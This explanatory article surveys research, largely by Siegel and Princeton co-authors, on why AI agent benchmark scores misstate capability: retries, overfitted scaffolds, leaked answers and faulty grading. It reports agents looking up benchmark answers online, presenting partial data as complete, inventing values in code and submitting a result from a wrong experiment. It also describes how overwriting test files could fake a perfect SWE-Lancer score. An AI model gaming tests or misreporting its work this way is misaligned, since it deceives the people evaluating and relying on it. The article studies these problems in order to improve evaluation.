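# Zachary Siegel and the Princeton group's argument that AI agent benchmarks overstate real-world progress

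## Who makes the argument and what it claims

Zachary S. Siegel is a machine-learning researcher who has co-written several papers on how to test AI agents, mostly with a group at Princeton University. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code or browsing the web, over many steps towards a goal. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically marked tasks, and people commonly read a rising score as progress. Siegel and the Princeton co-authors argue that a higher score does not by itself show that agents are more useful, because scores can also rise when a developer spends more on computing, when the agent bypasses the task, or when the marking is faulty.

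The claim concerns only what a benchmark score can prove. Someone who accepts it may still believe that agents improved enormously between 2024 and 2026, but needs evidence other than the score.

### How an agent gets its score

Suppose an airline writes fifty test tasks to measure how well AI agents handle customer requests. One task is to move a passenger, Ana Duarte, from her Friday flight to the earliest Saturday flight that costs no more.

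The agent that attempts this has two parts, a language model and a scaffold. The model chooses each step, but on its own it only produces text. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) defines the scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a model do such work. Here the scaffold would include the airline's rules, tools for searching flights and changing bookings, and logic for handling a search that finds nothing. Changing the scaffold makes a different agent, even with the same model, and may change the score considerably.

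Software called the evaluation harness runs the test. It loads a practice copy of the booking database, passes the task to the agent, records each step and calls the grader, which is code that checks the database for Duarte's new booking and returns a pass or a fail. (The evaluation harness is different from the scaffold, which *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, also calls the "agent harness".) If the agent passes 40 of the 50 tasks, its score is 80%.

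Problems at any stage of the test can make that 80% differ from the agent's ability. The task may be ambiguous. If nobody wrote down whether "costs no more" includes the change fee, a good agent can fail on a reading that half the airline's staff would share. The model's training data may have included the tasks and their answers. The scaffold's developer may also have seen the fifty tasks and written a routine for Saturday rebookings that doesn't help a customer who wants a refund. Or the practice database may go down for a minute, and the harness records the outage as the agent's failure.

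The grader can wrongly pass or fail an agent. Anthropic's guide describes an agent whose final message says a flight is booked when the database has no reservation. A grader that checks only that message would pass the agent. The guide also reports a real case in which a good solution failed. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, found a loophole in the airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem in the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. It failed the test even though its solution served the customer better than the expected one.

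The percentage score doesn't show what an agent did when it failed. An agent that leaves Duarte's booking alone and an agent that cancels it and charges a stranger's card both score zero on the task, a point that Kapoor and colleagues make about web agents in the HAL paper. An average also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. If an agent passes a given task three times in four, the chance that it passes three times running is 0.75³, about 42%, while the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. The 98% is the relevant figure for a programmer who can ask for several drafts and keep the one that runs, but an airline needs the agent to get this right every time, which makes the 42% more relevant.

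Researchers discuss these gaps in terms of construct validity, the extent to which a score measures the ability people take it to measure. A benchmark can have low construct validity even without bugs or cheating. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the group's argument, gives the example of NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about whole novels, some more than a million words long. A system can feed the entire novel to a model that accepts very long inputs, or it can first search for the relevant passages and feed the model only those.

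NovelQA gives the system all the questions about a novel at once, so the long-input model reads the book once and answers up to a hundred questions. In this setup, the search method costs about half as much. Real readers ask one question at a time, so the long-input model has to process the whole book again for each question. Kapoor and colleagues found that the two methods were about equally accurate in that setting, but search was more than twenty times cheaper. NovelQA's designers wanted to compare models, but a company choosing a product from their leaderboard would have overestimated the relative cost of search tenfold.

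### Siegel's part in the work

Siegel led the project that produced CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) tried to build a test with construct validity, which they describe as how well a test measures real-world performance. It tests agents on computational reproducibility, which means rerunning the code and data behind a published study to see whether the same results come out. Its 270 tasks are based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest of its three levels, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, and has to install everything else itself. It then answers questions about the output, such as the accuracy of a neural network after the tenth round of training.

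Some code gives slightly different numbers on each run, so Siegel and his colleagues ran every paper's code three times by hand and accept any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range where a further run should land. A task counts as solved only if the agent answers all of its questions correctly, and each task has at least one question that the agent can't answer by guessing.

To make grading reliable, Siegel and colleagues limited CORE-Bench to simpler cases. They started from 5,090 packages of code on the website CodeOcean and kept 90, requiring among other things that the code finish within 45 minutes, start from a fairly simple command and label its results. They acknowledge that not all real papers would qualify. All 90 papers are also reproducible, since the aim was to test whether an agent can run the code. A journal editor who checks submissions has the harder job of telling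 which papers are reproducible, and a CORE-Bench score gives no evidence about whether an agent can do that. Siegel and colleagues therefore go further than their own standard allows when they write that better performance on CORE-Bench "will directly translate" into better reproducibility in science. The best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks in 2024. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found the leading agents close to 100% on a corrected version.

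Siegel is also third of the five authors on *AI Agents That Matter*, which the group released in July 2024 and published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The HAL paper followed in October 2025, with Siegel fifth of roughly thirty authors. It presents a shared evaluation harness, tested on 21,730 agent runs, and a public leaderboard. The Princeton agent-evaluation group's web page, *SAgE*, lists the paper as accepted at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Siegel also co-wrote *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, from June 2026, which lists Siegel at MIT instead of Princeton, the affiliation given in the 2024 papers.

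Every publication in ML Anthology's author listing for Zachary S. Siegel has several authors, and no talk, post or interview on agent benchmarks by Siegel alone has been found. The public position is therefore the group's, and outsiders cannot tell who contributed which parts. Sayash Kapoor, Nitya Nadgir and Arvind Narayanan co-wrote all four of Siegel's papers on agent evaluation.

### The five recommendations

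*AI Agents That Matter* contains the argument in its first full form, and its authors turned it into advice for people who build and use benchmarks:

1. Report what an agent costs next to its accuracy, because models answer with some randomness and simply asking again can raise the score; on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, plain retrying schemes matched more elaborate and more expensive agents.
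2. Design agents for accuracy and cost together, for instance by paying once for a search that finds shorter prompts and so makes every later run cheaper.
3. Keep tests for people who develop models apart from tests for people who choose a product, who need prices in dollars and not a stand-in such as the number of parameters in the model.
4. Close off shortcuts with a holdout set, meaning test tasks that developers never see, and make those tasks less like the public ones the more general the agent is supposed to be.
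5. Standardise the scripts that run and mark the tests, so that other people can reproduce a score and two agents on one leaderboard have faced the same conditions.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that accuracy alone cannot identify progress, since retrying raises it without any new idea. Even researchers who care only about what agents can do need to know the cost, to tell whether a better design or a larger budget produced a gain. The group also argues that benchmark developers should prevent shortcuts, because designing one sound test is much easier than inspecting every agent that takes it.

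The Princeton group says the errors it found in evaluations on HumanEval and on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, "inflate accuracy estimates and lead to overoptimism about agent capabilities". Many published scores were higher than the best of the group's five reruns. Random mistakes should lower scores about as often as they raise them. The errors probably favor higher scores because developers look hard for bugs that lower their scores but have little reason to look for ones that raise them.

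### What the group meant by cautious optimism

In AI as Normal Technology's *New paper*, the July 2024 blog post that announced the study, the group gave a mixed answer on whether agents work. ChatGPT's data-analysis mode had been useful, but the Rabbit R1 and the Humane AI Pin, two gadgets meant to replace some phone use, had turned out too slow and unreliable. Devin, an "AI software engineer", still had a waiting list four months after its announcement. The group said it was "too early to tell" whether agents were all hype. These examples are now dated. Two years later, Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment in which people reproduced published results about twice as fast with an agent as without one.

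The post attributed much of the trouble to poor reliability. Its example is an agent that makes dozens of calls to a language model to book a flight, with a 2% chance of error on each call. With fifty calls, the chance of no errors is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the agent would make at least one error on most bookings. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never notices one. Kapoor and colleagues later saw agents in the HAL runs recover from failed steps, so a real agent may be less fragile than the calculation suggests.

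The group was "cautiously optimistic" that evaluation practice would change quickly. Researchers in the field usually publish their code and data, so other people can spot errors, and products that rely on misleading scores tend to fail publicly. Those failures can expose scores that are too high, but they won't reveal when a benchmark makes agents look worse than they are.

The group had already noticed that scores could be too low. Agent benchmarks mostly test agents without human guidance, and Kapoor and colleagues warned that this might lead researchers to underestimate how useful agents are. They cited work in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's score from 0% to over 86% on a set of hard programming problems. In September 2024 a second post, AI as Normal Technology's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, reported that a few days of programming had turned a general-purpose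 agent into a specialised one with more than double the accuracy on the hardest CORE-Bench tasks. The group concluded that ideas about "general" intelligence can lead people to underestimate progress as well as overestimate it.

By 2026 this had become central to the argument. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Siegel and his co-authors searched the records of agents' work for grading errors in both directions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, which Siegel did not co-write, that benchmarks "can both overstate and understate deployed capability".

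## How spending, shortcuts and leaked answers raise scores

### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to raise an agent's score is to let it try again. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a checker detects success. The agent fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.3 and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Because the agent stops once it succeeds, it needs only about 2.8 attempts per task on average (0.83 divided by 0.3). A developer can therefore raise a score from 30% to 83% for less than three times the money, without changing the model.

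Real attempts are rarely independent. At the extreme, an agent might always solve 30% of the tasks and never solve the rest. Retrying then leaves the score at 30% but takes an average of 3.8 attempts per task, because the agent makes all five attempts on every task it can't do.

Many tasks also lack an automatic way to check answers. Programming problems often come with example tests that an agent can run before it submits its code, but a booking agent has no similar test for whether it has misread a customer's request. Without such a check, a developer can collect several answers and keep the most common one. This helps only if the model tends to be right. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 70% of the time, a majority of five independent votes is right about 84% of the time. If the model is right only 30% of the time, voting lowers that to about 16%.

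With a checker and enough money, the gains can go on for a long time. Kapoor and colleagues cite results for AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. (A problem counted as solved if any of the ten best answers was right.)

### The HumanEval study

In 2024 the Princeton group tested whether published agents did better than simply retrying. It used HumanEval's 164 programming problems and three agents with public code. LDB debugs a program by following it as it runs, LATS searches through alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model reflect on what went wrong before trying again.

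The group compared them with three much simpler methods. "Retry" calls GPT-4 up to five times, until the code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random. "Escalation" starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4. The group ran every agent five times on the whole benchmark, with these average results:

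| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, single attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

The best version of LDB beat warming by a tenth of a percentage point, which is less than one of the 164 problems and not statistically significant. LATS cost over 50 times as much as warming and scored lower. One LDB variant, which used GPT-3.5 for debugging, cost $2.19, slightly less than warming, but scored 91.0%.

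Published comparisons had made the complicated designs look better. The LDB paper reported a score of 75.0% for GPT-4 on its own, so when an agent with the LDB debugger scored above 90%, the debugger seemed to have added more than 15 points. Kapoor and colleagues measured 89.6% for GPT-4 on its own, which left a much smaller gain to attribute to the debugger. They repeated the study with an older version of GPT-4, which still averaged 86.5% on its own.

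The study also shows that retrying helps less in practice than the formula implies. If GPT-4 had an independent 89.6% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, five attempts with a perfect checker would solve practically all of them, but retrying solved only 92.0%. GPT-4 tended to fail the same problems again, and a wrong program that happened to pass the example tests would have ended the retries early.

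Retrying raised scores by only two to four points here, so the study is modest evidence that it inflates them. It is better evidence that researchers had credited planning and reflection with gains that a much simpler method could match. HumanEval also left little room for a more complex design to improve scores, since the plain model already solved nine in ten problems. Kapoor and colleagues accept that techniques like planning and reflection may help on harder programming tasks.

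### Accuracy and cost together

To tell whether higher scores come from better design or more spending, the group plots accuracy against cost and looks for the Pareto frontier. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent, or mix of agents, is both more accurate and cheaper. Mixes count because a developer can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another.

GPT-4 on its own, which costs $1.93, is off the frontier, even though no single agent in the table is both cheaper and more accurate. A developer who sends a random 76% of the problems to warming and the other 24% to escalation also pays about $1.93, but gets 91.2% right on average instead of 89.6%.

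Designers can use the same plot to aim for both low cost and high accuracy. On HotPotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the group searched for prompts that were both short and accurate. These prompts cost 53% less to run with GPT-3.5 and 41% less with Llama-3 70B than those from a standard tool that optimises for accuracy alone, at similar accuracy. The search cost a few dollars, which the savings covered after about 1,300 questions.

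In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues extended the comparison with HAL, running nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts, each one agent's attempt at one task, cost about $40,000. The most expensive run was on the frontier in one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model, was on it in seven. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one agent cost $171 and another $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

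These frontiers go out of date quickly as prices change. They use prices from September 2025, and the price of OpenAI's o3 had already fallen by 80% since its release. The frontiers also depend on whether the group counted dollars or tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks when the group counted dollars, and in three of eight when it counted tokens.

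HAL also tested whether models do better when they reason longer before acting. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning effort did not improve accuracy. According to the paper's abstract, more effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 cases include ties. Most HAL evaluations were also single runs, without error bars. If extra reasoning had no effect, accuracy would still be equal or lower by chance in somewhat more than half of the comparisons, and 21 of 36 is 58%. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models was only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result may not apply to much higher limits.

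Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of spending on scores depends on what the money buys. Retries with a good checker raise a score almost automatically, whereas a more expensive model or a longer chain of reasoning may not raise it at all. A large budget still makes sense for finding out the most an agent can do.

### Shortcuts and holdout sets

An agent can also score well because its developer has seen the test. Agent benchmarks tend to have only a few hundred tasks, and a developer can write knowledge of those tasks directly into the scaffold. In principle, a lookup table would score 100% on many of these benchmarks. Subtler kinds of fitting are harder to spot, and developers may do it without meaning to.

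A holdout set guards against this only if it differs from the public tasks in the right way. Kapoor and colleagues sorted 17 agent benchmarks by how general an agent each one was meant to test:

| Level | What the agent should manage | What developers must not see | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under fixed conditions, such as US grade-school maths problems | Further examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
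| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights after the website's layout changes | Examples that differ from the public ones | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in one field, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Fully general | Tasks in many fields | Whole fields | 0 of 2 |

An airline that wants an agent to handle every customer request should therefore hold out whole kinds of request for testing, such as refunds. Testing the agent on more Saturday rebookings would not show whether it can do anything else. Mind2Web, the only domain-general benchmark that passed, held out two broad categories of website for testing.

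Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable holdout. Seven had none and no stated plan for one, and the other five held out tasks that were too similar to the public ones. The group even gave credit to developers who only intended to build a suitable holdout. It often had to guess how general an agent a benchmark was meant to test, because the developers hadn't said.

The group's main example of a shortcut is STeP, which led the WebArena leaderboard in 2024. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of sites such as Reddit and GitLab. STeP solved 35.8% of them, more than twice as many as the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over ten percentage points more than its nearest rival. It relied partly on policies its developers had written for the benchmark's tasks. For example, several tasks require visiting a Reddit user's profile, which STeP reaches by adding "/user/" and the user's name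 to the web address.

That works until Reddit changes its addresses, and the risk grows when an agent calls dozens of such policies in one task. STeP's policies would be useless on a website its developers had never seen, and Kapoor and colleagues expect its accuracy there to be "drastically lower". They report no test of this prediction, but it is very plausible.

They also concede that STeP's developers had a different goal, which was to build reusable policies for a fixed set of tasks known in advance. The design makes sense for that purpose, and a company that needs an agent for the same six websites might be happy with it. But the 35.8% score misleads a company that reads it as the share of ordinary web tasks STeP could do. WebArena had no holdout set, which could have prevented that misreading.

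### Leaked answers

Test tasks sometimes leak to an agent by accident. HAL's clearest case involves TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Its official code includes a "few-shot" scaffold, which puts worked examples in the model's prompt. In the airline part of the benchmark, the file of examples contained actual test tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on evaluations with the scaffold when they discovered this using Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search the records of agents' work. They then threw out all the scaffold's results. Someone who saw only the final scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

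Agents with web access can also come across a benchmark's answers online. AssistantBench sets research tasks on the live web, and its dataset was available on HuggingFace, a site where researchers share data and models. HAL's log analysis identified eight cases in which an agent found a correct answer there or in an online research paper. The abstract describes agents "searching for the benchmark on HuggingFace instead of solving a task", but the paper's three examples are milder. In two, the agent saw the answer and carried on without using it, and in the third it remarked that the dataset was for testing AI agents.

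Guessing was another shortcut on AssistantBench. One agent had to find snowfall figures for ten years, found them for only some of those years, and presented them as the full answer. The group also saw agents write made-up values into their code on CORE-Bench and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

HAL shows that such conduct occurs but doesn't estimate how much this inflates scores overall. Eight cases are few compared with the 1,634 records the group analysed across these three benchmarks, and nobody reran the affected tasks with the shortcut removed. People checked samples of Docent's findings and confirmed between 87% and 100% of them, but those samples covered whether agents had followed instructions and verified their work, not whether they had cheated. The group also didn't measure how many cases Docent missed.

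### Evidence from other groups

A project led by Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois has estimated the size of the problem for particular benchmarks. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up an Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist covers two main conditions. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and a pass should mean that the agent really did the task.

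Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws of the first kind, and seven had flaws of the second. A post on Kang's blog, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, reports "severe issues" in eight of the ten but doesn't define "severe". The project's web page, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives full marks on both conditions only to CyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

Some of TAU-bench's airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should refuse them. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns an empty response to every task. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. They also showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the test files without doing any of the work.

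The SWE-Lancer figure is the highest score an agent could get by cheating, and isn't evidence that any agent on a leaderboard had cheated. Zhu and colleagues estimated that KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, actually overstated performance by 31 percentage points because its tests missed many faulty programs. They also found errors that lower scores. When they applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark from Kang's group, they reduced its overestimation by 33 percentage points.

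This support is not fully independent of the Princeton group. Kang, Zhu and Jin also co-wrote the HAL paper, and Kapoor co-wrote the checklist paper. Still, anyone can repeat the TAU-bench experiment by running an agent that does nothing.

OpenAI, which is not part of this group, provided evidence about a benchmark it had created. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model is given a bug report and the code, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

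The main reason was leakage through training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, over as many as 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini could reproduce the bug report and the fix, including the line numbers, from a task's identification number alone.

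Such memories can make the difference between passing and failing. In one problem from Django, a web framework, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem statement doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that the parameter had appeared around that version. The problem was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

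OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hasn't memorized answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. Near that ceiling, a model can gain points by remembering the expected answer when better programming no longer helps. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It did not estimate how many points came from memory, so the size of the inflation is unknown here too.

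In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues considered overfitted scaffolds a much more serious problem than leaks into training data, because a developer can program the answers directly into an agent. OpenAI's findings suggest that training data leaks are more serious than they thought, at least for old public benchmarks built from popular code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder leaks in it. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The firm had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes to the code. Keeping the tasks secret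 would not reliably prevent such copying, because the code that an agent has to fix can come with the project's history.

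## How harnesses and grading errors distort scores in both directions

### Altered tests and wrong grades

A score also depends on the software that runs the test and marks the answers. When Kapoor and colleagues reran published agents in 2024, they found that developers reporting scores on the same benchmark had often used different versions of it. HumanEval's creators built it for language models, which only have to write a program from a description. Agents such as LATS, Reflexion and LDB also rely on the example tests in that description, but three of the 164 problems have none. The developers of Reflexion and LATS left those three out, while LDB's developers wrote the missing tests. LATS's developers also left out a fourth problem because of a technical error, and didn't report the omission. On WebArena, STeP's developers removed eight tasks for unclear reasons.

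Leaving out four of 164 problems can raise a score by at most 2.4 percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues found that faulty grading raised LATS's score slightly more, by about three points. LATS's developers had run some of its programs against only part of HumanEval's final tests, so wrong programs could pass.

The published score for LATS with GPT-4 was 94.4%, but the group's five reruns averaged 88.0% and the best reached 91.5%. A version of LDB that started from Reflexion's programs had a published score of 95.1%, but its reruns averaged 88.9% and the best reached 91.5%. Four of the six published agent scores were higher than the agent's best rerun, two of them by less than half a point. One published score was lower than the group's average.

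WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post, so an agent that does several posting tasks in a row gets blocked on the later ones. This affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in STeP's run, and two in a run of the original WebArena agent. Such blocks should make an agent look worse than it is, but STeP's logs show that it got credit for one task it hadn't completed. It had to post a question in a Pittsburgh forum about places to practise driving. The site told it to wait, it correctly reported that it couldn't post, and the grader recorded a success. Kapoor and colleagues mostly blame such errors on the lack of common standards, and hold benchmark developers responsible for setting them.

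### One harness for every agent

The group's remedy was HAL, a harness that runs each task on a separate machine. A developer only has to wrap an agent in a single function that takes in a task and returns an answer. The grading code is separate from the agent, so one developer can't use an easier version than another.

Only two of HAL's nine benchmarks had ever been run with the same scaffold on four or more of the models HAL tested. To compare models fairly, Kapoor and colleagues therefore chose standard scaffolds for each benchmark and changed only the model. This comparison is fair if a scaffold that suits one model suits the others about as well. HAL's own results cast some doubt on that, because on Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct.

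Results from a shared harness also depend on the companies that serve the models. Together AI, a hosting company, switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version of the model without changing the service's name, so runs before and after the switch tested different models. If a provider's rate limit stopped an agent and the scaffold didn't report the error, the harness counted the interrupted run as a wrong answer. On three benchmarks, agents met at least one similar obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The group didn't work out how many of those tasks the agents would otherwise have solved.

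### CORE-Bench, from one in five to 95%

Siegel's own benchmark became the main test of the loose-coupling assumption. CORE-Bench has 270 tasks because each of its 90 papers appears at three levels of difficulty, with the same questions at each level. Siegel and colleagues used 45 papers for developing agents and 45 for testing them. At the easy level the agent gets the output of the code and only has to find the answers in it. At the medium level it gets a command that runs the code. GPT-4o in the group's CORE-Agent scaffold, the best agent of 2024, solved 60% and 58% of the test tasks at these two levels, against 21% at the hard level. (The abstract of the Siegel and colleagues journal version, from January 2025, gives 19% for the hardest.)

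The scaffold already affected scores then. CORE-Agent was AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, with added hints and a check on the format of the answer file. Without these additions, GPT-4o solved only 6.7% of the hard tasks. Agents often got stuck repeatedly trying to install the same library, and when the group raised the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task, GPT-4o's accuracy on the development papers rose only from 26% to 31%.

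In November 2025 the HAL team tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, and it scored 42% on the hard level of CORE-Bench. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, and it scored 78%. Carlini also pointed out grading errors, and the score rose to 95% after the team corrected them. The team announced the result that December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

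The score had risen by 53 points in about a week, with no change to the model. The change of scaffold accounts for 36 points, and the corrections for the other 17. About two of those 17 points come from removing a task that nobody could solve any more, because its dataset had disappeared from the web. The rest come from regrading. (The percentages imply a net gain of seven passes, from 35 of 45 tasks to 42 of 44, although the team describes eight regraded answers.)

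The benchmark had therefore scored the Claude Code agent 17 points too low. The 36-point gap is a different kind of error, since 42% may have been a fair score for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent. That score was misleading only if read as the limit of what the model could do.

The choice of scaffold also changed which model looked best:

| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
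| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Judged only by the CORE-Agent scores, Opus 4.5 looked worse at this work than the older Opus 4.1, but it did far better in Claude Code. It also cost less there. HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists $87 for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps in the table could be noise, but a difference of 16 tasks out of 45 is very unlikely to be.

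The HAL team wasn't sure why the gap was so large. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weak models but hindered strong ones. Siegel and colleagues had guessed in 2024 that stronger models would need fewer such instructions.

Some of the grading errors came from requiring answers to fall within a 95% prediction interval. The group ran each paper's code three times and set the interval at m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3), where m is the mean of the three results and s is their standard deviation. This is roughly five standard deviations either side of the mean. If all three runs give exactly the same number, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. An agent whose computer gives 0.87120001 instead of 0.8712 then fails. In other tasks, the question was ambiguous and the grader rejected a valid reading.

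Nobody had noticed these errors because the agents of 2024 rarely got far enough to be affected by them. Most failures are the agent's own when it solves only a fifth of the tasks, but faulty tasks make up much of what is left once it solves four fifths, so these errors lower the scores of the strongest agents most.

### The corrected benchmark

In the June 2026 follow-up, Nadgir and colleagues used agents' logs to find errors in 15 of the 45 hard test tasks. Seven had faulty grading rules, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had an answer key that gave the lowest value on an axis when the question asked for the highest. In 20 tasks, an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper. One asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because the plotting software always assigns colors in the same order.

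In all, 31 of the 45 tasks had an error or a shortcut, and four had both, even though Siegel and colleagues had chosen the papers carefully. The shortcuts could raise scores and the errors could lower them, but the study doesn't give the net effect.

Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10 new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and several others 97.4%, so shortcuts don't explain the high scores. They then tested 12 agents on another 19 tasks, 17 of them from engineering, physics and economics, and scores ranged from 84% to 100%.

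They conclude that accuracy is saturated on both sets, meaning the top agents' scores are statistically indistinguishable. Their test is lenient because it replaces the number of tasks with its square root, so 39 tasks count as about six. On the 19-task set, two agents could be almost 29 points apart and still count as tied. Agents can clearly do this work outside the original fields, but the set is too small to show whether they do it somewhat worse.

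The corrected version still draws its papers from CodeOcean, so it keeps the bias towards reproducible projects that *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises in the original.

On the corrected benchmark, the gap between scaffolds in Carlini's result shrank from sixteen tasks to three, with Opus 4.5 scoring 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code. Nobody has established why CORE-Agent did so much better this time. Both the tasks and the grading had changed. The HAL team reported corrected scores only for Claude Code, so the earlier grading errors may also have lowered CORE-Agent's score. Some of the original 36-point gap may therefore have come from faulty tasks and grading rather than the scaffold.

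Other models still showed large scaffold effects. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold, and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. But a company's own scaffold is not always the best one for its model. Opus 4.6 scored 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 100% in CORE-Agent, the only perfect score.

Time limits may explain part of Opus 4.6's result. CORE-Agent had five hours for each task, and the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. Five of the seven failures by Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Claude Code were timeouts. In one of them, Opus 4.6 had already computed the right answer. But GPT-5.4 did badly in CORE-Agent despite the longer limit.

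One task shows that success can depend on the combination of model and scaffold. In the CORE-Agent runs, the links to the paper's data pointed to the wrong folder. Opus 4.6 noticed this, repaired the links and solved the task. GPT-5.4 found an empty folder, searched the web for the published result and submitted a number from a different experiment. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 ran the paper's code, traced a crash to a file path that was too long, changed one setting and got the right answer. Across all the runs, agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote it from scratch. Codex CLI agents repaired the code directly in 82% of cases, while CORE-Agent agents did so in 49%.

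A scaffold's name doesn't fully identify it, because different versions can produce different scores. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in one version of Codex CLI than in a later one.

Nadgir and colleagues argue that a saturated benchmark is still useful for comparing agents in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its "high" reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. The researchers also asked five agents how confident they were in their answers. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%. None was better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A scientist who uses such an agent would still have to check its results.

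### METR's scaffold comparison

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, checked in February 2026 whether evaluators who use their own scaffolds generally underestimate models, as CORE-Bench might suggest, and found no such effect. It usually runs models in two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. In Triframe, the model proposes several possible actions before each step, rates them and carries out the best one.

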